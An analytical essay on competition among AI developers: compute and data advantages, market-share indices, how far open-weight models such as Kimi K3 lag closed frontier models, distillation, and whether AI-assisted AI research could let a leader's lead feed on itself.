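The gap halves every time both firms increase their compute a thousandfold. But this requires the follower to match the leader's growth, which a poorly funded developer can't do. Suppose two firms start level, the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, and the follower's budget stays the same, so its compute grows only 49% a year as chips get cheaper. With these constants, the gap would widen for more than 11 years before it began to close. If better training methods also made everyone's compute three times as effective each year, the gap would start closing after about five years. The gap therefore closes much sooner if followers learn the leaders' methods, but Korinek and Vipra point out that developers have published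 much less about their methods since ChatGPT appeared.

A small gap in loss can also mean a large gap in what models can do, because a model that makes slightly fewer errors per step can complete much longer tasks. Diminishing returns imply that followers will eventually reach any fixed threshold, but the leader may have moved on to something more valuable by then.

That suggests a market divided by the difficulty of the work. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) describes a scenario in which cheap open models do most programming, drafting and searching, while expensive closed models serve a minority who need the best, for instance in new science or heavily regulated work. The leading firms could make money in such a market, as makers of luxury cars do, but investors seem to be financing data centres as if everyone were going to buy the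 expensive models.

### Does data lock in the leader?

More users give a developer more data, the data improves its model, and a better model attracts more users. The Toronto economist Joshua Gans has examined when this loop favours the firm that starts ahead. According to Korinek and Vipra's summary, the loop can help a firm that is behind if the value of additional data falls quickly enough.

Suppose a product's error rate is 1 divided by the square root of the number of examples it has learned from. A leader with 10,000 examples has an error rate of 1%, and a follower with 2,500 has an error rate of 2%. If each collects another 10,000 examples, the rates fall to 0.71% and 0.89%. The leader is still better, but customers would now find the two hard to tell apart. If the leader collected far more new data than the follower because it had more users, the gap would close more slowly.

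Gans also separates the data used to train a model from the data a customer supplies in a request. Training data mainly affects who can enter the market, while request data affects the cost and quality of what existing firms sell. *Market Power in Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) concludes that lasting market power depends above all on whether firms can trade data with one another. An entrant that can buy the data it lacks does not have to attract millions of users first.

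User data is probably a secondary issue for language models. Korinek and Vipra doubt that conversations with users are the main source of improvement. Reinforcement learning on mathematics or programming needs problems with checkable answers, which a developer can make or buy without users.

### Two rich entrants

Rich newcomers should be able to join the leaders if money is the only barrier. Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023, and 17 months later its model Grok-2 ranked third on the LMSYS leaderboard. Korinek and Vipra took this as a sign that the market was open to anyone willing to spend enough.

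Money and chips got xAI into the top group quickly but did not keep it there. By the spring of 2026, according to Second Thoughts, the company was losing important staff and had become too minor a competitor to use the data centre it was passing to Anthropic.

Meta was late to language models, so it gave its Llama models away, which cost it little because it earns its money from advertising. In November 2024 its best model was 73 points behind the leader on LMSYS, which means people would have preferred it to the leader in about 40% of comparisons. Llama 4 then fell behind, although Meta was spending heavily and the largest version used more training compute than most leading models of the time. Second Thoughts blamed dysfunction and frequent leadership changes. Meta has since released a new series of models called Muse, but Benaich's October survey did not count it among the three leaders.

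The essay also counted Google among the disappointments. Google had almost as many AI chips as Microsoft and Amazon combined, yet fewer than 1% of respondents to an informal survey of programmers' preferred tools chose Gemini. The survey was a narrow test, and Google looked much stronger by October.

These cases only partly fit the theory. Entry is expensive, as Korinek and Vipra argue, and few companies can afford it. But the companies that spent the most did not reliably get the best models, so something besides cost also limits the number of leaders. Second Thoughts suggests that early success attracts money, customers and good staff, which make further success more likely. A theory based on training costs alone would not have predicted that Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, would do better than Meta.

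### Shares, prices and profits in 2026

Economists often measure concentration by summing the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a market of N equal firms scores 10,000/N, so dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal firms that would produce the same score. Two papers from 2026 apply this index to AI and get very different results depending on what they count.

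| What the index counts | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms or countries |
|---|---|---|
| Market shares, early 2023 | 4,558 | 2.2 firms |
| Market shares, early 2026 | 2,086 | 4.8 firms |
| Frontier models released in 2025, by developer | about 490 | 20 firms |
| Frontier models released in 2026, by country | 5,539 | 1.8 countries |

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that OpenAI's market share fell from 65% to 34% in three years, while the combined share of the four largest firms fell from about 95% to 81%. The market remains highly concentrated under the 2023 US antitrust guidelines, which lowered the threshold for that label from 2,500 to 1,800 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index. The paper calls the market moderately concentrated, which was correct under the older guidelines.

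The paper also gives the Chinese company DeepSeek 13% of the market. That can hardly be a share of revenue, since Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. The decline in concentration therefore reflects usage more than revenue.

The other two rows come from *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on AI supply chains. Its sample includes 164 "frontier" models for 2025, most of which can't have been close to the best, so its figure for developers is weak evidence that the field is wide open. The figure for countries rests on only 23 models from the first seven months of 2026. In 2025, Chinese organisations released 48% of the models in the sample and American ones 41%.

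The same paper reports that in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models drew about 66% of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models, while American developers drew 33%. Its users can switch models easily and tend to watch prices. Their behaviour shows how little loyalty customers have when switching is easy, but it is a poor guide to how large companies with annual contracts or ChatGPT's subscribers behave. The market looked most concentrated when measured by revenue. *What if a few AI companies end up with all the money* described it in the spring as dominated by two giants, with Anthropic probably overtaking OpenAI.

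Prices roughly fit the theory of high fixed costs. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* compared what models cost to train with what their developers charge and found that a model ten times as expensive to train sells for about 2.7 times the price. Developers can recover the rest of the training cost by selling to more customers. This favours companies that already have many customers, since a newcomer with the same training cost has fewer customers to spread it over. However, this is only a correlation, and models that are more expensive to train may also cost more to run.

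Profits are harder to judge. Common Dreams' *'Working People Will Pay a High Price'* cites a Reuters report that Anthropic lost $80 billion in the first half of 2026. The company's compute and infrastructure costs in that period were less than $9 billion, so most of the loss must have another source, probably accounting charges that reveal little about whether its products make money. Its spending commitments are more informative. Common Dreams' *Will the AI Bubble Burst in the Face of the Working Class?* reports $657 billion in infrastructure deals, $498 billion of which Anthropic must pay even if it never uses the computing power. A company with commitments that large needs very large sales for many years, and a new competitor would have to find lenders willing to back something similar.

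### Four possible markets

Since the evidence points in several directions, Gahntz (2026), in *Who Wins AI?*, does not try to predict a single outcome. Maximilian Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, asks how interchangeable models will become and how much money it will take to build a competitive one. The answers give four possible markets:

| | Little capital needed | Much capital needed |
|---|---|---|
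| **Models interchangeable** | Generic AI: many firms sell cheap, similar models, as with drugs after their patents expire | Brent Crude AI: a few very large firms sell nearly identical models, as with oil |
| **Models different** | Specialized Frontiers: different firms lead in different fields, often thanks to their own data | Big AI: every generation costs more, and only the richest firms keep up |

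According to Gahntz, only Big AI would justify investors' valuations of the leading developers. It is also the only one of the four markets in which more money buys a better model that others can't match. In the Brent Crude market, training is just as expensive but gives nobody a lasting advantage, so a few firms survive without earning much from their models. A sudden new ability would move the market from Brent Crude towards Big AI, and it would move back when rivals caught up.

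The market in late 2026 seems mixed. For routine work, where programmers switch freely between cheap open models, it resembles Generic AI. At the frontier, three companies compete with models that are expensive to build but often interchangeable for customers. Chip makers and data centre owners do well in all four of Gahntz's futures. This agrees with Korinek and Vipra, who found fierce competition among models and a near-monopoly in the chips that run them.

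### If the boom ends

This argument assumes that investors will keep paying. By late November 2026, some had doubts. Krugman, in *After the Bubble Bursts*, noted that shares in the largest cloud companies had fallen 27% from their peak and that insurance against AI companies' defaults had become much more expensive. The investment newsletter Fat Tail Daily reported in *Off the Rails* (2026) that Anthropic's new shares were trading below the price at which the company had sold them.

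Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warns that a crash could make the dominant AI firms bigger (*How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, 2026). He compares AI to the American railroads and argues that these firms could absorb their failing rivals unless regulators act first.

Prospect's *AI’s railroad to corruption* cites an estimate by the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh that American spending on AI data centres from 2025 to 2032 will equal 3.63% of national income a year, compared with 2.24% spent on railroads between 1870 and 1890. Many railroad companies failed in the panic of 1873 and the slumps that followed. *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, a post from Princeton's technology policy centre, CITP, recounts that J.P. Morgan's syndicate reorganised bankrupt lines, and that by the early 1900s seven financial groups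 controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

In the entry model, rising training costs reduce S/F during a boom, and a smaller expected market reduces it in a crash. Either way, the market supports fewer firms. If S halves in a crash while F stays the same, nine firms become six. The survivors would probably be companies with other sources of income, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and not necessarily those with the best models. Anthropic and OpenAI depend much more on investors' confidence.

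A crash could also lower F, because bankrupt companies sell their chips cheaply. If F halved along with S, the market could support nine firms again, provided that someone would still lend to a newcomer. Princeton CITP suggests that open-weight models might have a similar effect. Unlike a railroad's track, which creditors could take over, a model remains available once thousands of people have downloaded it.

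## DeepSeek, Kimi and the other followers: how long a lead lasts

A free model does little to restrain the leading firms if it is years behind theirs, but open-weight models have stayed much closer than that. The first to alarm investors was R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI released o1-preview.

### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's app briefly passed ChatGPT at the top of Apple's App Store and that Nvidia's shares fell almost 20% a few days after the release. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips than expected. AI shares soon recovered.

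The widely reported cost of a little under $6 million is for V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1. In its technical report on V3, DeepSeek counted 2.788 million hours of training on Nvidia H800 chips and priced each hour at $2, which gives $5.576 million. The company later put the cost of the extra training that turned V3 into R1 at $294,000, about a twentieth as much, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. Epoch AI had estimated a larger share for the extra training, 18% of V3's compute.

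That total covers only the final training runs, with the chips priced at rental rates. DeepSeek's report on V3 left out earlier research, the trial runs that settled the model's design and data, salaries, and the price of buying the chips. Final runs are usually a small part of what a developer spends. GPT-4.5's run took about 8% of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024. If the same share applied to DeepSeek, its total bill for compute would have been about $73 million, still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion.

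Whether R1 matched o1-preview depends on the test. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put R1 12 points behind on a set of benchmarks from that period. By their measure, DeepSeek didn't catch up until it updated R1 in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview came out. They also write that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That must be an exaggeration, since Understanding AI reports that Chinese companies rushed to put R1 in their products. But R1 did shake the stock market more than it hurt OpenAI's sales.

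### Kimi K3 and the hardware it needs

Eighteen months later, on 16 July 2026, the Chinese startup Moonshot AI announced a much larger model, Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, almost twice that of DeepSeek's V4. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot chose to publish, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12.

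The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) scored K3 three points below Anthropic's Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index. K3 cost $0.94 per task, and Fable 5 cost $2.75. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, scored within one point of Fable 5 and cost $1.04. A customer switching from Fable 5 to save money could therefore get most of the saving from OpenAI, because K3 was only about a tenth cheaper than Sol.

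Few people who download K3 can run it. The published files take up 1.56 terabytes, even though Moonshot stores most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters in about half a byte each. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that one common program for running models needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips for K3, and that a recommended set-up for serving customers uses 64 or more processors. The best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below.

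Most users therefore rent K3 from a company that runs it. They still benefit from the open weights, because several hosts can offer the same model and compete on price, and no single host can withdraw it from everyone. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics chips have matched frontier performance within a year. People who insist on using their own computers have had to wait longer than people willing to rent.

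### How to measure a lag

Researchers usually measure a follower's lag by matching scores:

lag = D − T

A follower's lag is the number of days from when a leader first had a publicly available model with at least the same score to when the follower's weights became public. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses scores from the Progress Index, which Artificial Analysis keeps on one scale over time. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, on 4 November 2026. It scored 337, a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached on 1 September, so it was 64 days behind. By the same method, Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model was 71 days behind in July 2024, DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind and K3 was 95 days behind.

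The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. By 3 December, K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The average lag across all days is therefore longer than the average across release days, and the longer average is the one that applies to someone choosing a model on an ordinary day.

Because leaders' scores rise in steps, a small difference in a follower's score can change its measured lag by months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), GPT-5 scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 153.5 that November. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on 20 April 2026. Counting only those two leaders, K2.6 was 153 days behind, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first to score at least 151.6. If K2.6 had scored 149.9, just 1.7 points lower, its lag would have been measured from GPT-5 and would have been 256 days. The uncertainty in K2.6's score is several times larger than 1.7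 points.

Epoch AI allows for this by recalculating the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having plausibly caught up if the model beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. By that generous rule, open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. The average lag is six months if the open model's best estimate must be higher than the closed model's.

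The size of the gap supports the longer figure. Open models trailed by an average of 8 ECI points, and the highest ECI score has been rising by about 14 points a year, so the gap equals nearly seven months of progress. Epoch AI's estimate of four months is better read as the shortest lag consistent with its data than as the middle of the range.

### The estimates side by side

Some estimates cover the lead in hacking alone, because defenders want to know how long they have before anyone can download hacking abilities that companies now restrict. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released that June. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated network attack called The Last Ones, it got as far as Opus 4.5, released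 almost seven months earlier. AISI trusts the short-task result more because it has many more of those tasks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) instead compared the lengths of task that models can complete, using METR's data. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, and its technology chief has described the report as partly advocacy, but its figure is close to the others:

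| Source and date | Measure | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | METR's time horizon | 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly from photographs | 7 months |
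| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Progress Index, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release, 93 a month later |

None of these estimates is close to the two years it took for sixteen developers to overtake GPT-4, but they disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it was, and so did Cloutier and colleagues. In each of three periods since 2022, they found that an open model took about half as long as in the previous period to pass the closed model that began the period. Most recently, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. But three periods make a short series, and the researchers chose the benchmarks and starting models themselves. Epoch AI's general estimate of the lag rose slightly, from three months to four.

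In February, Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the Allen Institute for AI, took a middle view in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (Lambert, 2026). He thought the gap was holding steady at about six months and expected a lag of six to nine months to continue. He was surprised that the gap wasn't growing, given how much more the three leading American developers can spend.

### Why the gap depends on the test

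A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks compared those with public questions to those with private ones. For each benchmark, it set score thresholds, mostly five percentage points apart, and measured how long after a closed model an open model crossed each one. Open models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

The most likely reason is that developers of open models train harder for the public tests. They can train on similar problems without copying a question, and some questions probably leak into the training text as well. Hosting may also explain part of the difference. Owners of private tests often run open models through other hosts, rather than the developer's own service, to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. The private tests also covered more reasoning puzzles, so the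 two groups differ in subject as well as secrecy. Even so, a customer's own work is more like a private test than a public one, so I expect the lag on it to be closer to the longer figure.

Changing the tests in an index can abruptly change the measured gap between models. On 1 September 2026, Mozilla's copy of the Intelligence Index had K3 two points behind Fable 5. Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the tests, and later that month Tom's Hardware reported K3 at 44 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 53. The leading model had also changed, so the new tests account for only part of the wider gap. Points on the two versions also aren't equivalent.

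The gap also varies by type of work. Mozilla lists K3 as level or ahead in building websites and close in running command-line tasks. In professional knowledge work, such as reports and analyses that experts grade, Fable 5 led by 92 points on a chess-style rating scale, which means graders would prefer its work about 63% of the time.

A lag in months also doesn't measure how much the leading models improved in that time. AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged it significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Both can be right, because during those four months Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which was far better at writing exploits than Opus 4.6, the model that GLM-5.2 had matched. AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

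By October they had at least partly caught up. Epoch AI reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's programmers had published the fixes but not yet sent them to users. A published fix shows an attacker where the flaw is, so this is easier than finding a flaw from scratch. But it still requires the skill in which Mythos Preview stood out, and GLM-5.3 is free to download.

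### Models that nobody outside can test

All these estimates measure the lead from the day the leader releases a model. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the public could use Fable 5. If a developer had a model for 114 days before releasing it, and a follower matched it 95 days after the release, the developer's real lead was 209 days.

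Followers also hold finished models for a while before releasing them, so the leader's whole delay shouldn't count as lead. The correction matters most if the leader uses the model during those months, as Anthropic's staff did with Mythos Preview.

The estimates also cover only leads that have already ended, because a lag can't be measured until the follower has caught up. If followers took two years to match an ability, that lead wouldn't appear in the estimates until the two years were over.

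### Cheaper training helps both sides

Followers catch up partly because a given level of ability takes less money to use and less compute to train over time. Mozilla calculates that the price of using a model of GPT-4's quality fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or threefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained V3 with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a sixth of GPT-4's compute, and V3 scored 133 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) against GPT-4's 126. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level was falling almost threefold a year or faster.

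Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, separate two effects of this decline. The access effect is that more developers can afford any given ability, and the performance effect is that every developer, including the richest, gets more from the same budget. The largest spenders therefore tend to reach new abilities first, even while older ones spread.

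Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year, and that the leader spends $1 billion on each model and the follower $100 million.

| Year | Cost of the leader's first model | What the leader's budget would have cost in year 0 | What the follower's budget would have cost in year 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $1 billion | $100 million |
| 1 | $333 million | $3 billion | $300 million |
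| 2 | $111 million | $9 billion | $900 million |
| 3 | $37 million | $27 billion | $2.7 billion |

The follower can afford the leader's first model soon after year 2. By then the leader has a model that would have cost nine times as much as its first one at the start. The follower eventually matches each of the leader's models, always about two years later.

Real followers do far better than that. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eleventh of its figure for GPT-5, and K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. At a threefold decline each year, the compute needed to match GPT-5 should have fallen by a factor of only 1.7 in that time. Epoch AI calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative, but even at the low end of its range, K2.5 used less than a third of GPT-5's compute. Something besides the general decline must have helped.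 Moonshot may be more efficient, it may have trained with the benchmarks in mind, and it may have learned from the leaders.

### Methods, staff and distillation

Some of that learning is open to everyone. Rivals learned from the announcement of o1 that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked, and DeepSeek then published its own method along with R1. According to Lambert, Chinese developers routinely build on one another's published work, which helps each of them avoid some failed experiments.

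People carry methods between companies too. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Lambert says Silicon Valley staff go home and chat with friends at other firms about their models' technical secrets. These moves and conversations leave few records, and I know of no good estimate of how much they shorten the lag.

Distillation means training one model on another model's outputs. A developer sends a strong model many thousands of problems and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The weaker model can then imitate finished solutions instead of discovering them by trial and error. DeepSeek openly distilled its own R1 model, using R1's outputs to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen with 32 billion parameters, a small fraction of R1's size.

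Using a competitor's model in this way usually breaks its terms of service. On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, issued an advisory alleging that Moonshot had extracted data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. Mozilla's report describes the claim as "asserted, and unshown".

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Pretraining a model with 2.8 trillion parameters would normally have to start well before 9 June, so data from Fable 5 could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. Those stages can matter a great deal, as R1 showed. Moonshot could also have distilled earlier closed models over a longer time, though nobody has accused it of that in particular.

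Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the followers' catching up comes from distillation. Lambert thinks the share is probably large but falling, because a model trained with reinforcement learning learns from its own attempts and has less use for a teacher's answers. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the distilled data and once without. Moonshot could run this test, and outsiders could run a smaller version with an older open model.

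If followers depend on distillation, a leader can lengthen its lead by blocking suspicious accounts or by keeping its best model private, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Neither step would much slow a follower that relies on published methods and its own reinforcement learning.

### Does a short lag mean little concentration?

Open models handle a lot of work for very little revenue. Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* reports that open models processed nearly a third of all tokens on OpenRouter by late 2025. Tom's Hardware cites a Linux Foundation finding that closed models took 96% of the revenue on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. The periods don't quite match, but together the figures imply that a token from a closed model earned about 12 times as much as one from an open model. At that ratio, open models would collect only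 about 14% of the revenue even if they processed two-thirds of the tokens.

Open models are partly meant to be cheap, and customers gain what the developers lose in revenue. AISI found that, on hacking problems both models could reliably solve, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28. But developers use revenue to pay for the next training run, so a follower that earns a twelfth as much per token needs another source of money to stay close to the leaders.

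Customers pay the higher price because the newest models can do jobs that older ones can't. Lambert argues that closed models keep becoming able to do more valuable tasks, so open models are always catching up. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that OpenAI and Anthropic together have released a new model every 51 days on average since late 2025. A follower that is four months behind is therefore two or three releases behind. It eventually matches every ability, but by then the same few firms are ahead with newer models. If half of all spending goes to jobs that became possible in the past four months, the follower can compete only for the other half.

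That half is an assumption, and the true share could shrink. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* summarises the research firm RedMonk's argument that a model only needs to be good enough for the job. RedMonk takes the closed models of November 2025 as a rough standard for useful work and thinks open models reached it between April and July 2026. If most work needs nothing better, the leaders' newest abilities will earn them a shrinking share of the total.

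So far, customers have switched more slowly than benchmark scores suggest they could. Cloutier and colleagues found that K3 beat Fable 5 on their own set of benchmarks, but they still use Fable daily. They cite Anthropic's better products and the weakness of benchmarks. Business Standard reports that 73% of large companies have adopted closed models and 57% have adopted open ones. Developers in Mozilla's survey most often named infrastructure costs as a difficulty, followed by security and compliance. Only 17% complained that open models didn't perform well enough.

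Followers can also stop giving their models away. Meta, once the main supplier of open-weight models, kept its Muse Spark closed. @IT reports that Moonshot attached stricter licence terms to K3 than to K2, and that Alibaba restricts commercial use of its largest open model. It also reports that developers now wait longer between announcing a model and releasing its weights, more often for commercial reasons than for safety. In August DeepSeek raised its output price by 2.3 to 4.6 times. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) concludes that the long-term gap depends more on economics than on ability.

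For now, the short lag depends heavily on a few Chinese companies. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If the United States banned Chinese models, as some in Washington have proposed, Americans who need open weights would be almost twice as far behind.

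## AI that does AI research: whether a lead can feed itself

A developer whose model is skilled at AI research can use that skill to help build its next model before anyone else has matched the current one. Other skills, such as building websites or writing exploits, earn the developer money but do little directly to improve its next model.

Korinek and Vipra describe an intelligence feedback loop, in which a lab with better internal models than its competitors makes faster progress on its next version, which then speeds up the one after that. As long as further progress doesn't become harder too quickly, the leader's advantage keeps growing and it may end up with a monopoly. Their evidence in 2024 was modest. They cited Google's announcement that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code.

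The idea goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better machine, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". Korinek and Vipra treat this as the extreme case of a feedback loop that can start much earlier, with models that only assist human researchers.

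Many people now call the process recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. METR (2026) explains in a July note on a paper by nine economists that some people use the term for any feedback from models to their successors, while others require growth that keeps speeding up or research without people. The economists avoid the term and ask how strong the feedback is.

### When a lead grows

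A rough model shows what the loop needs:

pace of progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45 ÷ difficulty

Labour is the research done by people and models together, compute is the computing power the lab has for experiments, and difficulty is how hard the next improvement is to find. The exponents come from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who considers them uncertain.

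Suppose each new model doubles a lab's research labour while its compute stays the same. Progress then becomes 1.46 times as fast if the next improvement is no harder to find. If it is 30% harder to find, the pace still rises by about 13%, and the following model arrives sooner. If it is 60% harder, the pace falls by about 9% and the loop fades, although the models are still useful. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* says the loop depends on whether algorithms at least double in quality when research effort doubles and the number of chips doesn't change. Estimates from past research leave a good chance that they do, though the true improvement could be too small.

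Even if AI greatly speeds up AI research, the leader's lead in months need not grow. If two labs follow the same accelerating path four months apart, the follower gets the same faster research four months later, so the lag stays at four months. But the gap in ability grows as progress speeds up. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a four-month lag is a gap of 4.7 points when progress is 14 points a year, and 9.3 points when it is 28. For the lag to grow too, the leader needs an advantage that the follower won't get later, such as far more chips.

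Followers also learn from leaders, through published methods, staff who change jobs and distillation. Let G be the gap in index points. Suppose each point of lead adds f points a year to the leader's pace relative to the follower's, and the follower recovers a share s of the gap each year by learning from the leader. Then

change in G per year = (f − s) × G

If f is 0.3 and s is 0.5, a ten-point gap shrinks at first by two points a year. If f is 0.7 instead, the gap grows at first by two points a year, and then faster. Secrecy lowers s, and rising difficulty lowers f because the leader has to find ideas that nobody has found before.

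### Four times the labour, less than twice the progress

In spring 2026 Anthropic reported that staff thought Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Redwood Research, 2026), Greenblatt worked out what would follow if this were literally true. He took the claim to mean that AI helped Anthropic as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings.

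1. The compute for experiments doesn't increase, so research speeds up by 4^0.55, or about 2.15 times.
2. Better algorithms account for about two-thirds of AI progress. The rest comes from bigger training runs, which extra labour doesn't speed up. Overall progress is therefore 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or roughly 1.75 times as fast.

The answer depends heavily on the exponent for labour. Greenblatt considers values as low as 0.3 and as high as 0.7 somewhat plausible:

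| Exponent for labour | Speed-up in research | Speed-up in overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.55 | 2.1 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.7 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times |

Anthropic expected a much smaller effect. It estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take about ten times the productivity gain it had observed, or about a fortyfold gain if the observed one was fourfold. By Greenblatt's central estimate, a 5.3-fold gain would be enough. Anthropic did not explain its calculation. Greenblatt's formula gives the same answer only if the exponent for labour is about 0.25, and a fourfold gain would then speed up progress by a factor of less than 1.3.

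Greenblatt didn't take the fourfold figure at face value, and he thought Anthropic might not either. In the spring he guessed that the labour gain was about 1.55 times, which would make overall progress about 18% faster.

It is still unclear how far extra labour can make up for scarce compute. If labour is a poor substitute, thousands of automated researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, study this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, a small sample from a period when models did little research. The economists in METR's July note list shortages of compute, data and experiments as reasons why an acceleration might not last, but they did not find the evidence for any of these overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

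Compute could also strengthen the leader's position, because a lab whose models do research can use chips to do the work of staff. In the formula, a lab with ten times its rival's compute and an equal staff makes progress 2.8 times as fast. If models did all the research and ten times the compute ran ten times as many of them, it would make progress ten times as fast. That is an upper limit, since ten researchers working side by side achieve less than one working ten times as fast. Meta and xAI fell behind despite having plenty of chips, partly because of problems with leadership and staff. If models can do the research, such problems will matter less and money will matter more.

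### What Anthropic has measured

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The figure passed 90% in September, according to Anthropic's share prospectus. The typical engineer added eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In the third quarter, according to the prospectus, the typical engineer added more than 45 times as much as in 2024.

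Anthropic concedes that counting lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain. When code becomes easier to produce, engineers write more of it, including tools they would once have done without. In a July 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa tried to convert the eightfold increase in code into a gain in research. In the simplest version of the model, research speeds up by 8^β, where β is the weight of coding in research. If β is one-third, eight times as much code means twice as much research. Kwa concluded that the real gain was more than twofold, though others at METR disagreed. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling research labour makes overall progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

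Work that AI doesn't speed up also holds back the rest. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

Experiments give a better idea of which parts of research Claude can do. With each new model, Anthropic runs a test in which Claude has to make the code that trains a small AI model run faster. Anthropic sets the goal and the scoring in advance. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

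In a more open-ended project, Claude agents looked for ways a weak model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined time and about $18,000 of compute. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and how to score it. The result also did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

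Anthropic also tested research judgment, where it thinks people are still ahead. It found 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work turned out, judged whether the model or the person had the better idea. Mythos Preview won 64% of the time, compared with 51% for Opus 4.5 five months earlier. The test shows that the models are improving, but not that they have better judgment than researchers, because Anthropic picked only moments when the person had gone wrong.

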